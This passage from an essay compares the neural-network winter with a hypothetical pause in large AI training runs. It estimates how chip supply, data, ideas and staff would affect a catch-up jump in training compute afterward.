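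Sudden jumps were also more common in features that are not the main purpose of a technology, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's argument, since people presumably put less effort into improving them. Grace leaves open whether effort is the reason.

The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change came with a jump. The deep learning revival looks similar, because errors in image recognition kept falling quickly after AlexNet and training compute grew faster without a sudden change in its level. But a pause seems to be a poor predictor of a jump, since sudden progress in the graphs Heninger studied more often followed accelerating growth.

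### One revival, picked because it succeeded

People study the neural-network winter because neural networks came back. A historian who picked one famous revival could tell the same story about it whether five or fifty of every hundred stalled approaches eventually revived. So the case of neural networks, however well documented, cannot show how likely a stalled approach is to revive.

Other approaches have gone as long without a comparable revival. Expert systems, which rely on specialists' knowledge written down by hand, lost favour around 1990 and have not returned as a leading approach to AI. Computers have become vastly faster since then, but this did little to reduce the work of writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Lisp machines did not come back either. Support vector machines have not regained their lead in image recognition since 2012, despite faster computers and larger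 image collections.

Some of these may still revive. In 2005 neural networks would have been on the same list as expert systems, and an observer would have had trouble telling the two apart by their recent results. One clue was that LeCun's group had predicted in 1998 that larger training databases would favour neural networks, so there was reason to expect more from them as data and computing power increased. There is more reason to expect a revival when a stalled approach is known to lack a particular input, though its supporters can usually name something it lacks.

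## How far the history applies to AI today

AI is booming in 2026, so a comparison with the neural-network winter has to assume a future stall, caused by technical problems or a law. A large jump after the stall would require inputs to keep growing during it, as graphics chips improved during the winter while gamers paid for them.

### AI now pays for its own chips

In the quarter to July 2026, data centres brought in $89.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue, according to Nvidia (2026). In the next quarter, they brought in $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, or 93 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The remaining $8.2 billion came from everything else Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for gamers.

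The chips have also become more specialised. AlexNet ran on the same graphics cards as video games, but a leading AI chip now costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs a fast type of memory made mostly by three companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

Graphics chips passed the first test for an overhang in 2012, but today's AI chips fail it. The factories that make them partly pass. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of these chips, also makes smartphone chips, and the companies that make their memory also supply memory for cars and games consoles. If AI companies stopped buying, those other customers would still pay for some progress in manufacturing, though probably not for new chips designed to train neural networks.

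### Would a stall in AI slow the chips too?

Jeffrey Heninger made this argument in a 2023 article for AI Impacts. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so he expects a ban on AI progress to slow the development of both, whereas the usual picture of an overhang assumes that an input keeps developing at the same pace during a pause. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines. Nvidia's figures make his argument stronger than it was in 2023.

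One reply is that the installed chips, the factories and the designs would survive a pause. Much of the demand would survive too, since people would still want to use existing models and a ban on larger training runs would not stop them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference, which means running finished models for users, and the rest for research and training.

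Chip makers also have more orders than they can fill, so losing some orders might not reduce production at first. Nvidia has $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware, and expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in the financial year that begins in early 2027. Unless Nvidia renegotiated these contracts, parts for new chips would keep arriving for at least a year after a pause began.

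This reply works best for a short pause in only the largest training runs. In a long slump like the neural-network winter, customers would lose interest and the existing chips would age. According to Epoch AI, the last frontier model trained on a recent leading chip came a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Chips bought in 2026 would be badly outdated after fifteen years, and nobody outside AI would have paid for their successors.

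### A second overhang after 2022

Steve Newman argues in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) that the AI boom since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has drawn on another overhang. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Most office work had also moved to computers, where software could take it over.

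Chip factories and digital text are inputs to AI that grew for other reasons. Office work is mainly a market for AI, so it affects how fast companies can earn money from a model. That money can then pay for a larger model.

Newman's account matters for the strong claim because no AI winter preceded this overhang. Neural networks had been improving for ten years when ChatGPT appeared. An overhang can evidently form without a stall, as long as AI uses only a small share of what the world produces. As that share grows, another overhang becomes harder to form.

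Some of Newman's figures are too high. He writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, but he also says it doubles every seven months, which would give only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. Epoch AI has estimated a similar rate of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 1,000-fold figure may leave out older chips, which would make the growth look larger. Even 170-fold growth is very fast for a physical product.

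Newman thinks this overhang is turning into a shortage. Rental prices for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had been falling but have recently risen sharply. One analyst he cites expects AI to take most of the world's production of ordinary computer memory in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports estimates that the supply of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about 10-fold. The two figures are hard to compare directly, but rising prices for four-year-old chips are good evidence that few usable chips are idle.

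### How much larger a training run could be now

Companies could still move chips from other work to training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The rest may have been in use, since Google and Meta also use AI chips for other products and cloud companies rent them to many customers.

A rough calculation shows how much one company could gain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s. Suppose it had used all of it to train a single model for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds. If each H100 is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 30 percent of that, the total is:

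1.7 million × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about five times the compute used to train Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP), the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI. It would also have left no compute for experiments or for serving OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents. That stock could theoretically do about 60 times the computation of Grok 4's training in the same period, but it would fall far short of that because the chips are spread across many sites and would have to exchange results constantly. The same problem would have kept Titan from training AlexNet in seconds.

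After 2012, idle resources supplied about a 3,000-fold increase in training compute over six to eight years. Most of the increase came from money that companies had not yet spent on chips. A similar increase in spending is no longer possible. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 3,000 times that would be $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year at market exchange rates.

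### Larger runs take longer to prepare

Krizhevsky could train AlexNet on two graphics cards sold in shops. By contrast, the leading machines described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Someone has to build a site for such a machine and connect the power before training can start.

Epoch AI has estimated how long AI projects take, from planning to model deployment, at different levels of investment in compute.

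| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

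On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. Investors also prefer to expand in steps, because they want to see what one model earns before they pay for the next. If the trend up to mid-2025 continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's budget. The analysis assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in money terms, but the company's planned spending for 2026 is about three times its 2025 spending. Lead times can also be much shorter than usual. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is therefore uncertain, though a new power plant or chip factory is unlikely to be ready in a few months.

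Any jump after a pause depends partly on whether construction continues during it. If companies kept building, large sites would be ready when the pause ended. If they stopped, much of the catching up would have to wait one to three years for new sites to be built.

### Text, video and private records

Language models don't need paid labels like ImageNet's for their basic training, because they learn to predict the next word in ordinary text. That let companies use existing writing much faster than Fei-Fei Li's team could label photographs. But the amount of text has to grow along with the compute used for training.

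Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule from 2022, developers enlarge the network and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so a run with 25 times as much compute needs five times as much text. People would keep writing during a two-year pause, but they seem very unlikely to add four times as much text as already exists.

Video and private records could supply more data. Since most office work happens on computers, companies hold large amounts of messages, documents and code that are not on the public web. By the second test, most of this is raw material, because AI companies need the owners' permission to use it. According to Second Thoughts, leading American AI companies rarely publish their methods any more, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much usable data is left.

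AI systems can also produce data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in a piece for AI Impacts that a chatbot's operator can learn from how people use it. A pause that stopped only training would still let operators collect this usage data, but a ban on offering new chatbots would reduce it. Some of the data that may matter most for future models would therefore stop growing if AI stopped advancing, unlike the photographs that accumulated in the years before ImageNet.

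### Can ideas build up without larger experiments?

Neural-network researchers kept developing ideas during the AI winter, though slow computers limited what they could test. Whether researchers would do the same during a pause today depends on how much compute they need to develop new ideas.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 innovations used to train two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the result was similar for a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow new ideas dramatically. However, among the innovations that used significant resources,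 the compute required doubled every year.

Counting innovations treats minor and major improvements alike. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers (a network design built around attention) and Chinchilla scaling, could account for most of the progress in language-model algorithms between 2017 and 2023. Both save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from growth in compute. The finding relies on extrapolating from experiments to larger runs, and the experiments did not cover every innovation.

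*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the most valuable advances tend to depend on scale. When the researchers tried several advances on a small model, the scale-dependent ones did nothing or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size tested. Similarly, rectified linear units mattered much more for AlexNet than for Karpathy's small network.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate discovering an idea from discovering that it is valuable. For example, a hypothetical method might save nothing in a training run of 10^18 FLOP (a factor of 1), with that factor doubling for every hundredfold increase in compute.

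| Training run (FLOP) | Compute needed with the old method, relative to the new one |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 2 |
| 10^22 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 8 |
| 10^26 | 16 |

A researcher limited to the smallest run could invent the method but would have no reason to keep it. Someone who could train with up to 10^24 FLOP would already see an eightfold saving and could guess that the saving would grow with larger runs.

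If training runs were capped at today's size, researchers would therefore still be far better equipped than those of the neural-network winter. They could run very large experiments, and according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Ideas could build up under such a cap. Under a strict limit on all experiments, researchers could probably still find many small improvements, but fewer of the important ones.

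### People who can train large models

In 2012 three people produced AlexNet, and only a few groups had the skill to attempt something like it. The field is now much larger. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model, and hundreds of AI startups that have raised at least $100 million each. These figures count companies rather than researchers, but they imply a far larger workforce than the summer schools of the neural-network winter could have trained.

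People also move easily between companies. Newman reports that key staff have been leaving xAI and that several engineers at Google DeepMind threatened to quit if they had to stop using Claude, a model from Google's competitor Anthropic. In the years before AlexNet, people with similar skills had few employers to choose from.

Heninger expects capital to leave first if a ban makes AI look like a poor investment. Experts would leave more slowly but take longer to bring back. Even if 10 percent left each year without replacement, 81 percent would remain after two years, so a short pause would do much less damage than the AI winter could have done.

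The departures might still matter if they came from a few important teams. After AlexNet, published methods and free software allowed most ImageNet contestants to switch to deep neural networks within a year. Much of the know-how for training the largest models now stays inside companies, so outsiders would find it harder to replace a team that broke up.

### Would progress catch up?

If larger training runs were paused, hardware might keep improving, and companies might then use all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Heninger gives the example of a five-year ban followed by a very rapid rise to the old trend. Researchers would then have less time to study each new generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to it. On this view, steady progress might be safer than a pause.

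Stein-Perlman argues that rapid catch-up growth needs two conditions. First, the restriction must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, companies must be able to return to roughly where they would have been without the restriction. The neural-network winter provides some evidence on the second condition but almost none on the first, since no law held neural networks back.

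A restriction could end suddenly if it had a fixed expiry date, a court struck it down, or a government became alarmed by progress abroad. Heninger thinks an extension is more likely, because the supporters of a ban would still be influential when it was due to expire, and the industry opposing it would have less money. That is a reason to doubt that a jump would happen soon, but it doesn't show that the jump would be small if the ban did end. Stein-Perlman suggests a limit that rises gradually, which would let companies use new hardware in steps.

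On the second condition, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with as much compute in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute matters most and companies could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, they would also need the ideas and practice developed between 2018 and GPT-4. The history after 2012 supports the second answer for image recognition, where ResNet won with a new design and only about 20 times AlexNet's compute.

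AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue and new staff, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would interrupt this. Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up is therefore even less realistic than if progress depended on chips alone. Heninger goes further and expects growth after a ban to be about as fast as before, or slower.

Part of Heninger's case has weakened since 2023. He assumed that new technologies depend on hype because they are often not yet profitable, so a ban would drive investors away. AI companies may still need outside money, but they now have very large numbers of paying customers for existing models. They could keep selling those models during a pause in larger training runs, and they would have a strong motive to resume. A pause would also give weaker companies time to catch up with the leaders, so more companies might be ready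 to start a large run when it ended.

How far the history applies today therefore depends heavily on which work stops. A general slump would shrink nearly every input, while a pause limited to the largest training runs could leave companies with more chips, better methods and most of their staff.

### Two years without larger training runs

Suppose that for two years nobody trains a model with more compute than the largest run so far. Before the pause, training compute for leading language models was growing 5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for the period since 2020. The world's stock of AI computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest yearly figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose also that the largest run uses the same share of the world's chips and takes the same number of days before and after the pause.

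If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year pause, the next run can be 2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 6.8 times as large as the last. If each doubling takes twice as long, the stock grows about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.6-fold over the two years. Without a pause, training compute would have grown 5 × 5 = 25-fold.

| Chip stock during the pause | Size of the next run compared with the last | Months of growth at the old rate of 5-fold a year | Increase in its share of chips needed to reach 25-fold |
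|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at the old rate | 6.8 times | 14 | 3.7 times |
| Grows at half the old rate | 2.6 times | 7 | 9.6 times |
| Does not grow | 1 time | 0 | 25 times |

Even in the first case, a two-year pause would build up only enough chips for about fourteen months of growth in training compute, because training compute has been growing faster than the stock of chips. The next run would be about a quarter of the size it would have been without the pause. Companies could make up the difference only by giving a single run a larger share of their chips, which would leave fewer for paying customers and other research.

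The 25-fold figure may be too high. Epoch AI expected companies to sustain 5-fold growth for only another year or two by moving more of their chips to training. If growth would have slowed anyway, a training run after the pause would be closer to the path expected without a pause.

The capacity of the largest single site may be a better guide than the world's total stock, since chips working on one model need fast connections. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After two years, the next run could be about 11 times as large at that rate, or 3.3 times as large at half that rate, and both are less than 25 times.

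Better algorithms would add to the jump. If they halved the compute needed every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition, two years of progress would reduce it by a factor of about 6. A run with 6.8 times as much compute could then achieve what would have taken about 43 times as much with the old methods. The gain would be smaller if important ideas needed larger experiments. It could also be smaller because nobody would have learned from runs of intermediate size. Under Chinchilla scaling, the 6.8-fold run would also need 2.6 times as much text.

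Halts of a few weeks are too short to test any of this. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a two-week halt holds back growth of about 6 percent, far less than the uncertainty in most estimates of that compute. A model released after the halt might be much better than the last one, but the halt is unlikely to be the reason.

The chip industry's behaviour matters much more in a longer pause. After the five years in Heninger's example, the stock would have grown about 120-fold at the old rate but only 11-fold at half that rate. The higher figure is especially doubtful because AI is running out of chip production to take over from other uses. Second Thoughts describes a common expectation that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, after which computing capacity could not keep growing at its current pace, even without a pause.
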